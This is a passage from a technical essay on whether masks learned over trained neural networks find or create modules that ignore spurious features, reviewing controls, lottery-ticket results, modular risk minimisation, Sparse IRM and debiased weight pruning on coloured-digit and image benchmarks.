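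Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests why deleting weights can work like training. They pruned networks with the lottery ticket procedure but froze the removed weights at their random starting values instead of at zero, and the networks did worse than with ordinary pruning. They then set a removed weight to zero only if training had moved it towards zero, and froze the others at their starting values. This worked as well as ordinary pruning when they removed few weights, and better when they removed many. They conclude that "masking is training", meaning that deletion helps because it moves weights in the direction training was already moving them.

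Masks can also overfit, even when the search keeps drawing new ones at random. Zhou and colleagues had to stop the search early for the two deeper image networks because the learned masks overfit so badly.

### Why existence alone is a weak claim

*A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* describes another method, by Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), that also produced good classifiers from frozen random weights. The method gives each connection a score, updates the scores with the straight-through estimator and keeps the top-scoring connections. The survey credits Malach and colleagues (2020) with the first proof of the theorem mentioned earlier, that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork about as accurate as any given target. Their proof covers any target with bounded weights and any bounded distribution of inputs.

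Deletion alone can approximate a trained weight. Suppose the target has a weight of 0.37 between two units, and the random network has five parallel routes between the corresponding units, with strengths 0.62, −0.41, 0.18, −0.85 and 0.57. Keeping the first three routes and deleting the others gives a total of 0.39. Each additional route doubles the number of possible combinations, so a few more routes allow a much closer match. The first proof required a random network far larger than the target, but later proofs used sums like this one to reduce the extra width to a logarithmic factor.

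The target in the theorem could be a perfect digit recogniser that ignores colour, so a large enough network contains an invariant module before any training. Claim A, that some mask over the trained weights beats the dense network when the correlation breaks, could then be true for reasons unrelated to training. For Claim A to be about what a biased network has learned, it has to compare trained weights with untrained ones. The claim should be that the trained weights yield a better module, or an equally good one from fewer search images or a simpler mask.

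### How much information a mask can hold

Counting masks gives a rough idea of how much a search can add. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Choosing which 10% of a million weights to keep takes

log₂ C(1,000,000, 100,000) ≈ 1,000,000 × (−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9) ≈ 469,000 bits

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The labels of the 60,000 MNIST training images amount to 60,000 × log₂ 10, or about 199,000 bits. So there are far more masks of this size than ways to label the whole training set.

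This means that counting can't rule out that every possible labelling has a mask that fits it. It doesn't prove that such masks exist, since many masks compute the same function. Counting can rule this out for much sparser masks, because there are too few masks that keep fewer than about 31,000 of the million weights to cover every labelling.

Testing on new images rules out memorisation, but a mask could also encode a general method of recognising digits, which may take fewer bits than memorising images. Logistic regression on MNIST pixels has 7,850 parameters, which take up 62,800 bits at eight bits each, and it classifies about 92% of ordinary MNIST images correctly. A 469,000-bit mask has room for several such classifiers, so good accuracy on separate test images doesn't show that the trained weights contained the module.

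Masks over whole filters give the search much less room to create a module. De Moura Matos and colleagues searched a coloured-digit network of 531,210 weights with only 240 mask parameters, one for each filter, so the final mask holds at most 240 bits (30 bytes). With 1% conflicting training examples, their best masks raised accuracy on uncorrelated digits from 88.9% to 96.1%. Because the mask holds so little information, almost all the information the subnetwork uses to tell digits apart must have come from the trained filters.

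### Searching networks that lack the feature

The most direct control is to repeat the whole search, with the same data, penalty and number of steps, on a network that has not learned the feature. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, did this with BERT, a language model. They learned masks over its neurons for labelling parts of speech, finding the grammatical links between words (parsing), and spotting names. Each search also trained a new output layer. They then repeated the searches with random values in BERT's encoder, the part that relates words to their context, and again with random values in both the encoder and the representations of individual words. Scores are out of 100.

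| Task | Pretrained | Encoder reset | Everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| Parsing | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Names | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |

Part-of-speech tagging has the highest score, but most of that score remains when the encoder is random. Parsing has a lower score but is much better evidence that the encoder had learned something, because resetting the encoder lowers the score by 33 points. Masks were also less able than full training to create a solution. With everything reset, training all the weights gave a parsing score of 74.48, compared with 39.84 for the mask.

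Two further results from Cao and colleagues suggest that the search found a module rather than created one. The weights that survived the search were concentrated in particular layers of pretrained BERT, which differed by task, but were spread evenly in the network with a reset encoder. The scores for parts of speech and parsing also stayed high when the search could only switch each of 72 whole weight matrices on or off, though those 72 bits don't include the trained output layer.

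For coloured digits, the experimenter would learn one mask over the biased network and another over an untrained copy, then test both on new images in random colours. If both score 95%, the first result is no evidence that the biased network contained a digit module. If the biased network scores 95% and the untrained copy 60%, training contributed something that masking alone could not. The untrained copy may be at a disadvantage because its weights have a different range of sizes. Using a copy of the biased network with the weights shuffled within each layer would avoid this, because shuffling rearranges the weights without changing their sizes.

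An untrained network also lacks general image features, such as edge detectors, which a search could turn into a digit recogniser. A stricter control is a network trained only to classify the colour of randomly coloured digits, using the same output unit for green that the biased network uses for 3. Learning shapes would not help it do this task. If a search with balanced data still produces a good digit module from this network, the search must have mostly created the module rather than found it.

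The failed searches on digits with 0.1% conflicting examples come close to this control. De Moura Matos and colleagues take the dense network's chance-level score to mean that it relied almost entirely on the background colour, and even the rival method FFW, with unbiased search data, reached only 19.9%. These failures seem to count against the hypothesis, but they support the method by showing that a mask search does not produce a digit recogniser from just any trained network. How far this finding extends to masks over single weights depends on which version of FFW was used. *Debiasing surgeon* (Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues, 2024) introduced FFW in two versions, one that masks single weights and one that masks whole units. If the comparison used whole filters, it provides little evidence about the far larger masks in the original oracle search.

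The failure in *Agree to Disagree* can't serve as the same kind of control. Because the correlation was perfect, the search could work without the harder feature, and creating a recogniser for it would not have helped.

The search can also find part of a module and create the rest. Training may have produced good shape detectors in the early layers, and the mask may then have created a new route from them to the output by deleting whatever interfered. Resetting only the later layers before the search would test this. If the search still produces a good module, its early part was learned and its later part can be made by masking.

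### Giving the search a meaningless task

Researchers who train probes on a network's activations have the same problem, because an accurate probe may have learned the task on its own. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes measuring this with a control task that has no real pattern. Each word in the vocabulary is given a fixed, random part of speech, so a probe can label new sentences correctly only by memorising each word's label. The paper defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

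A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, a selectivity of 26.0 points. On the real task alone, the two probes look equally trustworthy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, still presents selectivity as a guard against reading too much into a probe's results.

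The idea also applies to masks, with a small change. The experimenter could assign a random class to each of the 100 combinations of digit and colour, learn a mask for this assignment over the same frozen network, and test the mask on new drawings. Low accuracy would be reassuring because it would mean the search can't produce an arbitrary function of digit and colour.

A high control score would be harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through an entire language model, and it scored 74.48% on random parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Such a small gap usually indicates a poor probe, but the paper's other tests suggested this was a good one. The paper's explanation is that control tasks assume the probe does all the memorising, when a large model can help. A mask search also works through the entire network. If the network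 represents digit and colour well, even a random function of the two is easier to build, so a high control score may partly reflect what the network had already learned.

Hewitt and Liang also restricted the number of training examples, expecting a general rule to need fewer examples than memorisation. This improved selectivity for parts of speech, but for grammatical links it lowered accuracy on the real task too much. The same restriction would be easy to try with masks. The labels of 300 balanced digits contain only about 1,000 bits. If a mask learned from those 300 images lets the network classify new digits much better than a classifier trained from scratch on the same images, most of the ability must have been in the network already.

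### Comparing other masks and new conditions

If a random mask of equal sparsity improves out-of-distribution accuracy as much as the learned one, the gain comes from making the network smaller rather than from the choice of weights. A mask that keeps the largest weights tests whether ordinary pruning would have done as well. In the comparison by De Moura Matos and colleagues, only the learned one of these three masks beat the dense network.

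Comparing the learned mask with random masks can't show whether the search found a module or created one. A random mask contains no information from the search data, so the learned mask should beat it in either case. The random masks need to match the learned mask's sparsity in each layer, because removing half of a small output layer can do more damage than removing half of a large hidden one. Shuffling the learned mask within each layer keeps the sparsity the same.

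A useful check is to draw many random masks and look at the best as well as the average. In the linear model with one invariant weight and fifteen spurious ones, a quarter of the masks that keep four weights include the invariant one and make no errors at test, while the rest are wrong half the time. The average error is 37.5%, but anyone who tried ten such masks would very probably find one that makes no errors.

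Another test checks for abilities that the search data could not have supplied. Suppose the search uses only the digits 0 to 7, in random colours, and leaves the output connections for 8 and 9 in place. The experimenter then shows the module randomly coloured 8s and 9s and checks which of these two outputs is higher. The search used no labels for either digit, so if the module separates them better than the dense network does, the shape information must come from the trained weights, and the mask has removed the influence of colour even for digits that were not in the search.

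A failure would be weaker evidence, because the search may have deleted the weights for 8s and 9s, as it did the weights for unneeded commands in the experiments of Csordás and colleagues.

### When different searches find different modules

Repeating a search with new random draws shows how far the result depends on luck. The usual measure of overlap between two masks is their Jaccard similarity, the number of weights that both keep divided by the number that at least one keeps. For two random masks that each keep a share k of the weights, it is about

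k / (2 − k)

Two random masks that each keep 1% of the weights have an expected overlap, measured as intersection over union, of about 0.005. This rises to 0.05 when each keeps 10% and 0.82 when each keeps 90%. The 93% overlap that Csordás and colleagues found between repeated searches on CIFAR-10 would therefore be remarkable for sparse masks, but less so for masks that keep nearly all the weights. High overlap also doesn't prove that a module existed before the search. Repeated searches over the same random weights might agree too, so the untrained copy is again the right comparison.

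Low overlap does not refute claim A either. Suppose the linear model has two copies of the invariant input, each with a weight of 0.5. The model makes no errors if we keep only the first copy's weight, or only the second's. These two modules share no weights, but both rely only on the invariant feature. The spare subnetworks in the arithmetic networks of Csordás and colleagues are similar.

In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026), Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov found that a sparse trainable subnetwork need not be unique. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as school mathematics, while updating only a random 1% of the weights. In models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, nearly all of 20 random subsets did at least as well as training every weight. The subsets overlapped no more than chance predicts, with a Jaccard similarity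 of about 0.005. Performance held up with as few as 0.05% of the weights but dropped sharply at 0.01%.

Unlike the masks in modular introspection, the masks in this experiment left the other 99% of the weights in the network at their pretrained values, so the chosen 1% never had to work alone. Adewuyi and colleagues explain their result by arguing that each training step matters in only a few directions, which almost any large enough set of weights can reproduce. Their result shows that many small sets of weights are enough to adjust a model that already works, but not that a network contains many small subnetworks that can each do the task unaided.

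Non-uniqueness is a more serious problem when the alternatives behave differently. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen found in *The Heuristic Core* that a single fine-tuned language model can contain several subnetworks that perform equally well on data like the training data but generalise very differently. For coloured digits, one mask might select a subnetwork that uses shape and another might select one that uses colour, and both would score the same on aligned images. A search on such images could return either, and reporting only the best of several runs would hide this.

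I think a module can be useful without being unique. Claim A requires only one good mask, and someone who wants a classifier that ignores colour can use any mask that works. But finding such a mask doesn't show that "this is where the network recognises digits". If there are several adequate modules, the dense network might use one of them, all of them or none. It is then more useful to compare the modules' answers on unfamiliar images than their weights, because if the answers agree, the choice of module matters little in practice.

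### Which controls the published searches ran

The original oracle search is hard to judge by these standards. In their slides, Zhang and colleagues list ablations on the importance of initialisation and the type of colour relationship, but no search over untrained or colour-only weights. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) adds that Zhang and colleagues used data balanced in digits and colours to extract one subnetwork that predicts only digits and another that predicts only colours. This shows that the result depends on the target function, as it should. But a mask flexible enough to create a digit recogniser could presumably create a colour recogniser too, since colours are easier to recognise than digits.

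The last-layer refits reported earlier showed that networks trained on similar coloured digits had usually learned shape, which makes it less likely that the search created the module from scratch. The refits don't show how much of the route from shape to output the mask had to build. Digits are poorly suited to testing this because masks over random weights already do so well on them. CIFAR-10 leaves more room to see what training contributed, because a plain learned mask over random weights scores ten points below trained weights there.

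Nahon and colleagues conclude that an unbiased subnetwork "typically exists" in ordinarily trained networks, and that these networks learn the non-spurious correlations later in training. Searching copies of one network saved at different points in training, starting with the untrained weights, would test both claims. If the search finds a module that already exists in the network, that module should improve as the network learns shapes, whereas a module created by the search could be good from the beginning.

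De Moura Matos and colleagues provide the best-controlled evidence for coloured digits. Their masks are too small to hold much of a digit recogniser, they beat random and magnitude pruning, and they fail on a network that had apparently learned only colour. That failure is slightly weaker evidence about their own search than about FFW's, because their search data also contained fewer conflicting examples than in the successful cases. Running the same search over 240 untrained filters, with the data held fixed, would remove this doubt and would take little compute.

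## Retraining the subnetwork and training sparse from the start

The searches and controls described so far did not change the trained weights. Claim B is that the mask remains useful even if we reset the surviving weights to their initial values and retrain them on the same biased data. This is not obvious, because using colour lowers the loss on the biased data during retraining, just as it did the first time.

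### Modular risk minimisation

The method that Zhang and colleagues built on claim B is modular risk minimisation. Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *REST*, write out its three stages:

1. Start from random weights θ₀ and train the dense network for N steps with the usual classification loss.
2. Learn a mask over the trained weights by minimising the same loss plus a penalty on the scores, as in the search for a digit module.
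3. Keep the weights with positive scores, reset them to their values in θ₀, and train this subnetwork for another N steps.

This is close to the lottery ticket procedure of Frankle and Carbin, but with a learned mask.

Zhang and colleagues also combine the method with the robust training methods, calling the combination with invariant risk minimisation ModIRM and the one with risk extrapolation ModREx. Another variant, the oracle version, uses an oracle search as its second stage.

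The oracle version is the cleaner test of claim B. The final weights are trained from θ₀ on biased data, so information about the test conditions can reach the final network only through the mask. If the oracle version beats the plain one, the mask must carry information about which features to trust, and that information must survive retraining. The plain version tests claims B and C together, because its mask must also be found without unbiased data.

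### Why retraining could help

In the linear model with sixteen weights, we can calculate what retraining does. With the loss e^(−score), the invariant weight grows at a rate equal to the average loss. Each spurious weight soon settles at 1.47, and from then on it multiplies the average loss by

2√(p(1 − p)) = 0.436

for p = 0.95. Fifteen such factors make the loss tiny, so the invariant weight has almost stopped growing by the time it reaches 4.9. Removing one spurious weight removes one of these factors. Because the invariant weight grows like a logarithm, it then ends up higher by −ln 0.436, or about 0.83, after the same amount of training.

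The mask that keeps the invariant weight and four spurious ones had a test error of 6.25% with the trained weights. After retraining from small initial values, the four spurious weights return to 1.47 each, or 5.9 in total, but the invariant weight reaches about 4.9 + 11 × 0.83 = 14.0. The spurious inputs can no longer outweigh the invariant one, so the test error falls to zero. The retrained subnetwork still uses the spurious features, but each spurious weight is now about a tenth of the invariant weight instead of three tenths.

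Retraining can therefore improve on the trained weights, at least when the mask keeps the invariant weight. If the mask removes that weight, the test error is 50% no matter how long retraining lasts.

### Large gains on digits, small ones elsewhere

Wang and colleagues compared modular risk minimisation with dense training on three datasets. One has digits on coloured backgrounds, and the other two have objects cut out of photographs and placed on ten plain colours or ten real scenes. Each dataset has two training environments. For the digits and the coloured objects, about 18% of the images conflict in one environment and 36% in the other. For the scenes, the figures are about 9% and 27%. Test backgrounds are random. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

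| Training method | Digits, dense | Digits, subnetwork | Coloured objects, dense | Coloured objects, subnetwork | Scenes, dense | Scenes, subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2 | 81.0 | 59.2 | 60.7 | 27.4 | 26.7 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 78.0 | 89.3 | 62.9 | 64.5 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| Risk extrapolation | 87.8 | 92.2 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| Group robust optimisation | 62.9 | 80.5 | 66.8 | 66.2 | 31.3 | 29.4 |
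| Trained on random backgrounds | 94.0 | – | 75.8 | – | 45.5 | – |

On the digits, the subnetwork gained between 4 and 19 points. On the other two datasets, the difference was at most 2 points and sometimes negative. A mask can't make up for an invariant feature that the network barely learned, and the objects in those datasets are hard to learn even without a spurious correlation, as the last row shows. The dense networks also fitted almost every training image, so they had probably memorised many of the conflicting ones.

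The gain on digits also seems to need many conflicting examples. Zhao and colleagues tested coloured digits with far fewer. With 0.5% conflicting examples, the subnetwork's accuracy was 43.5%, compared with 45.7% for ordinary dense training. With 1% the scores were 70.3% and 69.6%, and with 5% they were 92.8% and 93.2%. On CIFAR-10 photographs with a different kind of image corruption for each class, the two methods scored within a point of each other.

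The exception was a set of face photographs in which gender is correlated with age group. On test images that conflict with this correlation, accuracy rose from 41.8% to 53.5%, still close to the 50% expected from guessing between two age groups.

### Initial values and changed colours

Zhang and colleagues ran two ablations, which are experiments that change one part of a method to see how much it matters. The first tested the importance of initialisation. Frankle and Carbin had found that their tickets lost their advantage when given new initial weights, and the same could be true of modules. If a module needs its original initial weights, its advantage doesn't come from its pattern of connections alone.

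The original values could matter because a mask derived from a trained network can turn that network's initial weights into a rough digit recogniser, as *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* showed. This would give the third stage a head start. The same connections would lose most of this advantage with new initial weights.

The second ablation examines the relationship between digits and colours, and from it they claim that the learned structure is invariant to that relationship. If they are right, the mask isn't merely fitted to one pairing, such as green with 3. But a random mask contains no information about colours, so it would be equally insensitive to the pairing. The result is therefore evidence for a useful structure only if the learned mask also outperforms random ones.

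### When the dense network has dropped the invariant feature

Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, object that pruning after training may be too late. A large network trained on limited data might fit its labels using only spurious features and noise. Pruning would then delete the connections needed to compute the invariant feature, and resetting the remaining weights would not restore them.

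They support this with a linear model trained by invariant risk minimisation in two environments. It has d_inv invariant inputs, d_s spurious ones and d_r that are pure noise, and the environments supply n₁ and n₂ examples. Their Proposition 1 says that if

d_inv + d_s + d_r > n₁ + n₂

then a model that uses every input reaches zero loss. Fitting all the labels exactly means solving n₁ + n₂ linear equations, and a system with more unknowns than equations generally has a solution. Since every error is then zero in both environments, the penalty for differences between environments is zero too. Using only the invariant inputs can't give a lower loss, and with noisy labels it usually gives a higher one.

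A corollary covers the worst case, in which a model that ignores the invariant feature can also reach zero loss. This is possible with 100 examples in each of two environments, 20 spurious inputs and 300 noise inputs, because there are 320 unknowns for 200 equations even without the invariant inputs.

The proposition shows that such solutions exist, but not that training finds them. In this linear model without a penalty, gradient descent from zero weights finds the exact fit with the smallest weights, which generally gives some weight to the invariant inputs. The last-layer refits also suggest that biased deep networks often retain the invariant feature. If the labels have no noise, as Zhang and colleagues assume, the invariant inputs reach zero loss as well, so the objective favours neither the right solution nor the wrong one.

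The remedy that Zhou and colleagues propose, Sparse IRM, is to limit the size of the network throughout training. They learn the weights and the probabilities of keeping them at the same time, and require these probabilities to sum to at most K. For the linear model, they prove a guarantee when K equals the number of invariant inputs. If each environment has more than

Q₁ + Q₂ ln(d/δ)

examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the invariant inputs give a strictly lower loss than any other selection of at most K inputs. Here d is the total number of inputs, and Q₁ and Q₂ are constants that depend on the problem. The limit works because a few inputs can't fit many noisy labels by coincidence, so the penalty can again distinguish invariant features from spurious ones. In practice nobody knows the right K, but Zhou and colleagues report that their results are not sensitive to it.

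They compared the methods on networks with three hidden layers of varying width, trained on 50,000 coloured digits with noisy labels. The colour correlation was reversed at test time. All the methods in the table except the reference networks use invariant risk minimisation.

| Data and method | Width 64 | Width 160 | Width 256 | Width 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, dense | 59.8 | 68.5 | 66.1 | 60.2 |
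| Two classes, pruned after training | 62.0 | 68.3 | 68.9 | 69.3 |
| Two classes, Sparse IRM | 63.5 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 73.6 |
| Two classes, no spurious feature | 72.6 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 74.5 |
| Ten classes, dense | 56.4 | 63.4 | 65.0 | 57.5 |
| Ten classes, pruned after training | 62.5 | 64.7 | 65.5 | 55.9 |
| Ten classes, Sparse IRM | 65.1 | 67.3 | 68.2 | 69.5 |
| Ten classes, no spurious feature | 76.4 | 76.6 | 76.1 | 75.7 |

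The dense networks got worse beyond a certain width, while Sparse IRM kept improving. Modular risk minimisation, which prunes after training, also kept improving on two classes. On ten classes, its accuracy fell from 65.5% to 55.9% as the width grew from 256 to 640, ending below the dense network's.

The results for ResNet-18, a much larger network, are mixed as well. On coloured objects, modular risk minimisation, which prunes after training, reduced accuracy from 72.5% to 58.4%. Sparse IRM raised it to 87.4%, close to the 87.9% of a network trained without the spurious feature. But when the invariant feature was a CIFAR photograph and the spurious one an MNIST digit, modular risk minimisation raised accuracy from 51.3% to 56.7%.

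Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the two-class networks of width 640 still carried colour information. They trained a two-layer decoder to predict colour from each network's internal representation, using digits whose colour was unrelated to the label. The decoder was right 89.2% of the time for the dense network, 83.4% for modular risk minimisation and 50.0%, the same as guessing, for Sparse IRM. This is fairly strong evidence that the Sparse IRM network had stopped using colour.

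The limit on size did little without the invariance penalty. At width 640 on two classes, ordinary training scored 22.6% without the limit and 23.5% with it. Training with the penalty alone scored 60.2%, and adding the limit raised that to 73.6%. So the limit helped mainly by preventing overfitting that would have made the penalty less effective.

However, Sparse IRM learns its weights and mask together rather than extracting a subnetwork from a trained dense network, so it does not directly test claim B. It could succeed even if dense networks contained no subnetwork worth retraining.

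### Other signals for choosing the structure

If sparsity alone adds little, the signal used to choose which weights to remove should matter a lot. Several other methods choose the structure during training, each using a different signal.

SFP, the method of Wang and colleagues, treats a training example as dominated by the spurious feature if its loss falls below a threshold, because networks tend to fit aligned examples first. It then penalises the network's internal responses to these examples, which weakens the channels they depend on most. The threshold formula includes the shares of aligned and conflicting examples, which a user may not know. A neatly drawn digit may also have a low loss because its shape is easy to recognise, so the penalty could weaken shape detectors as well.

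On the coloured digits, SFP reached 84.3% accuracy, compared with 81.0% for modular risk minimisation. Combined with risk extrapolation, it reached 93.4%, close to the 94.0% from training on random backgrounds. On the scenes, SFP improved on ordinary training by only one point. Accuracy depended heavily on the penalty's strength. In one series of runs, it was 73.0% with 28% of the network pruned, 86.3% with 57% pruned and 76.2% with 74% pruned.

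REST, the method of Zhao and colleagues, starts with a sparse network and repeatedly replaces the smallest weights with new connections. It uses knowledge of which training examples conflict to give those examples 10 to 80 times the usual weight in the loss. With 1% conflicting examples, REST scored 72.1% on coloured digits, compared with 69.6% for ordinary dense training and 60.1% for the same kind of sparse training without the reweighting. The main comparison doesn't include a dense network with the same reweighting, so sparsity may not have contributed to the gain.

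EVIL, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Winning Prize Comes from Losing Tickets*, introduced, uses labels for the environment that each example comes from. After some ordinary training, it keeps the largest weights and then revises the mask every 300 steps:

1. Use the kept weights to predict the class, and remove those with the smallest gradients, since they contribute least to that task.
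2. Use the removed weights to predict the environment, and restore those with the smallest gradients, since they respond least to differences between environments.

The number of weights exchanged shrinks to zero during training. A restored weight with a small gradient for the environment may not be useful for predicting the class, but the next revision can remove it.

Huang and colleagues tested EVIL on DomainBed, a collection of image datasets in which the test environment is absent from training. Averaged over seven datasets, ordinary dense training scored 63.8%. The sparse methods compared as follows:

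| Weights removed | Modular risk minimisation | Sparse IRM | EVIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59.0 | 60.3 | 62.7 |
| 40% | 62.3 | 63.7 | 64.8 |
| 60% | 64.2 | 64.8 | 66.3 |
| 80% | 60.8 | 61.7 | 63.7 |

Modular risk minimisation beat dense training only with 60% of the weights removed, and by less than half a point. It's odd that all three methods did worse than dense training at 20%, since those subnetworks are the closest to the dense network. If the gain at 60% came from deleting harmful weights, one would expect a small gain at 20% rather than a loss of up to five points.

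Two further experiments by Huang and colleagues bear on whether the signal matters. When they replaced the environment labels in EVIL with class labels, accuracy fell throughout. They also measured how much each weight's gradient varied between environments. In the networks from modular risk minimisation and Sparse IRM, the kept weights varied almost as much as the removed ones, so these methods had not clearly separated stable weights from unstable ones. The gradient evidence is indirect, because a gradient describes how the loss would change if a weight were adjusted slightly, not what the weight currently does.

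*Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization* (Pei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also uses environment labels. A small added network computes a gate between 0 and 1 for each channel. Training reduces the information that the gated channels carry about the environment while preserving information about the class. The gates depend on the input, so the network uses different channels for different images and there is no fixed subnetwork to extract.

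Pei and colleagues' best result on tumour detection in tissue images from different hospitals was 86.6%, compared with 76.4% for the best competing method. On animal photographs from camera traps at new sites, it was 33.1%, compared with 28.8%. However, their method also mixes image styles during training and penalises changes in the network's response to them. They do not test the gates without these additions, so the gains can't be attributed to sparsity.

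Ashok, Devaguptapu and Balasubramanian (2022), in *Learning Modular Structures That Generalize Out-of-Distribution*, use the pattern of connections to choose which features to keep. They assume that the necessary features are those that many units in the next layer reuse. One penalty on the mask encourages each unit to have few outgoing connections, and a second can remove all of a unit's outgoing connections. Their stated aim is to keep features that are useful across environments, but neither penalty depends on the environment, so any information about environments has to come from the rest of the training loss.

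When a convolutional network was tested on coloured digits with the training correlation reversed, the two penalties raised its accuracy from 35.2% to 38.2% with ordinary training and from 67.7% to 71.9% with invariant risk minimisation. As in the Sparse IRM experiments, limiting the connections added a few percentage points, while the invariance penalty added more than thirty.

### Would a random mask do as well?

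Desai and colleagues noted in 2019 that recent work had also cast doubt on the merits of the original lottery tickets. Much of the doubt concerns the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Frankle and Carbin had themselves found that on deeper networks their procedure needed either a low learning rate or a gradual increase to a higher one.

*Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2018) compared the original initial weights with new random ones. The original weights helped only at a low learning rate, where the networks were less accurate overall. At the usual higher rate, new random weights did just as well. One likely explanation is that a low learning rate keeps the trained weights close to their initial values, so a mask chosen for the trained weights also suits the initial ones.

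In *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) randomly rearranged the connections within each layer while keeping their number the same. This made little difference to the accuracy of subnetworks retrained from their initial weights. Their accuracy depended instead on how many connections each layer kept.

These experiments measured accuracy on ordinary test data, so they don't refute claim B. A mask could be no better than a random one on aligned examples and still help on conflicting ones. But they show which comparisons claim B needs. The experimenter would retrain both the learned mask and a copy shuffled within each layer, once from the original initial weights and once from new ones, at a learning rate that suits the dense network:

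- If the learned mask wins with both sets of initial weights, the pattern of connections itself favours the invariant feature.
- If it wins only with the original weights, the mask and those weights probably work together as a head start.
- If the shuffled mask does equally well, the benefit comes from the size of the network or of its layers.

The linear model shows how the last of these could happen. If a mask keeps the invariant weight and any seven spurious ones, the invariant weight reaches about 11.5 after retraining and the seven spurious weights add up to 10.3, so the subnetwork makes no test errors. Half of all random masks that keep eight weights include the invariant one and therefore give subnetworks that make no test errors. A deep network may have many routes that carry shape information, in which case almost every random mask would keep some of them.

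If random masks did as well, claim B would still be true, because the dense network would contain a subnetwork that retrains to better out-of-distribution accuracy. But this would not be evidence of what the dense network had learned. One could skip the first two stages of modular risk minimisation, pick a small network at random and train it from the start. Claim A would be unaffected, since it concerns the trained weights.

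The evidence suggests that size alone doesn't explain the 19-point gain on coloured digits. Limiting the size of an ordinary network added about one point in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, and sparse training without reweighting did worse than dense training in Zhao and colleagues'. However, these experiments used different data and sparsity levels, and neither group retrained a shuffled copy of the learned mask. I think claim B is plausible for digits with many conflicting examples, but there is only weak evidence that the learned structure is responsible.

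## Finding the module when only biased data are available

Claim C is that someone with only biased data can still find the module. Plain modular risk minimisation relies on this, since it learns the mask with the ordinary loss on the biased training set. On coloured digits with few conflicting examples, its subnetworks did no better than dense networks. The linear model suggests this is because keeping the spurious weights lowers the loss as long as the correlation holds. Later methods give conflicting examples more influence on the search, and differ mainly in how they identify those examples.

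### Guessing from a biased network's mistakes

Park and colleagues assume that nobody has labelled the colours. Their method, debiased contrastive weight pruning, guesses which training images conflict from the mistakes of a second network, which they deliberately make more biased than usual:

1. Train the second network with a loss that favours images it already finds easy, and flag the training images it still gets wrong.
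2. Train the main network in the ordinary way and freeze its weights.
3. Learn a mask over these weights, giving the flagged images extra weight and adding an alignment loss.
4. Delete the weights that the mask removes and finetune the rest, which means training them further from their current values.

The loss in step 1 is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label and q is usually 0.7. Its gradient equals the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss multiplied by p^q. This factor is 0.93 for an image with p = 0.9 and 0.12 for one with p = 0.05. A blue 3 that the network misclassifies as a 7 therefore has little influence on training, and the network continues to use colour.

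Step 3 gives flagged images extra weight by a factor of 80, but the paper describes this in two ways that don't quite agree. The formula multiplies the average loss on flagged images by 80 and adds the average loss on the others, so flagged images get almost 99% of the total weight. The implementation is described as drawing flagged images 80 times as often. If this applies to each image, 249 conflicting images among 55,000 would make up only 27% of the search data, even with perfect flagging. In data with ten random colours, 90% of the images conflict, so the formula slightly overshoots that balance and drawing each flagged image 80 times as often falls well short of it.

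The alignment loss acts on the outputs of the last hidden layer. One part pulls each flagged image towards the other images of its class. Another pulls unflagged images towards flagged ones of the same class and away from each other. Park and colleagues use the linear model to motivate this loss. With fifteen spurious inputs and p = 0.95, two training examples of the same class have an average cosine similarity of 0.82 (it is 1 when two vectors point the same way), while a training example and a test example of the same class average 0.06. A mask that keeps only the invariant input raises both averages to 1.

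The table shows accuracy in per cent on unbiased test images. In Corrupted-CIFAR10, each class of photographs usually has its own kind of corruption, such as blur.

| Data and share of conflicting examples | Ordinary training | Modular risk minimisation | Debiased contrastive weight pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, 0.5% | 62.36 | 60.98 | 93.41 |
| Coloured digits, 1% | 81.73 | 80.42 | 95.98 |
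| Coloured digits, 2% | 89.33 | 89.31 | 97.16 |
| Coloured digits, 5% | 95.22 | 95.23 | 98.02 |
| Corrupted-CIFAR10, 0.5% | 22.02 | 23.92 | 35.90 |
| Corrupted-CIFAR10, 1% | 28.00 | 27.77 | 41.56 |
| Corrupted-CIFAR10, 5% | 45.66 | 47.00 | 56.17 |

The 31-point gain on digits with 0.5% conflicting examples is large, and the training set had no colour labels. But accuracy was measured after finetuning, which also gave the flagged images extra weight. The results therefore show that the whole procedure works on biased data, but not how much of the gain comes from the mask.

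### How much pruning adds to reweighting

An ablation by Park and colleagues partly separates the two. It uses digits with 1% conflicting examples and a simpler optimiser, which lowers the accuracy of ordinary training from 81.73% to 43.10%.

| Pruning | Extra weight on flagged images | Alignment loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 43.10 |
| Yes | Only while learning the mask | No | 50.29 |
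| No | Yes | No | 73.20 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 79.28 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 84.79 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 87.96 |

Reweighting alone adds 30 points. Reweighting and the alignment loss together add 36 points, about four fifths of the full method's gain, without removing any weights. Pruning then adds 9 to 12 points.

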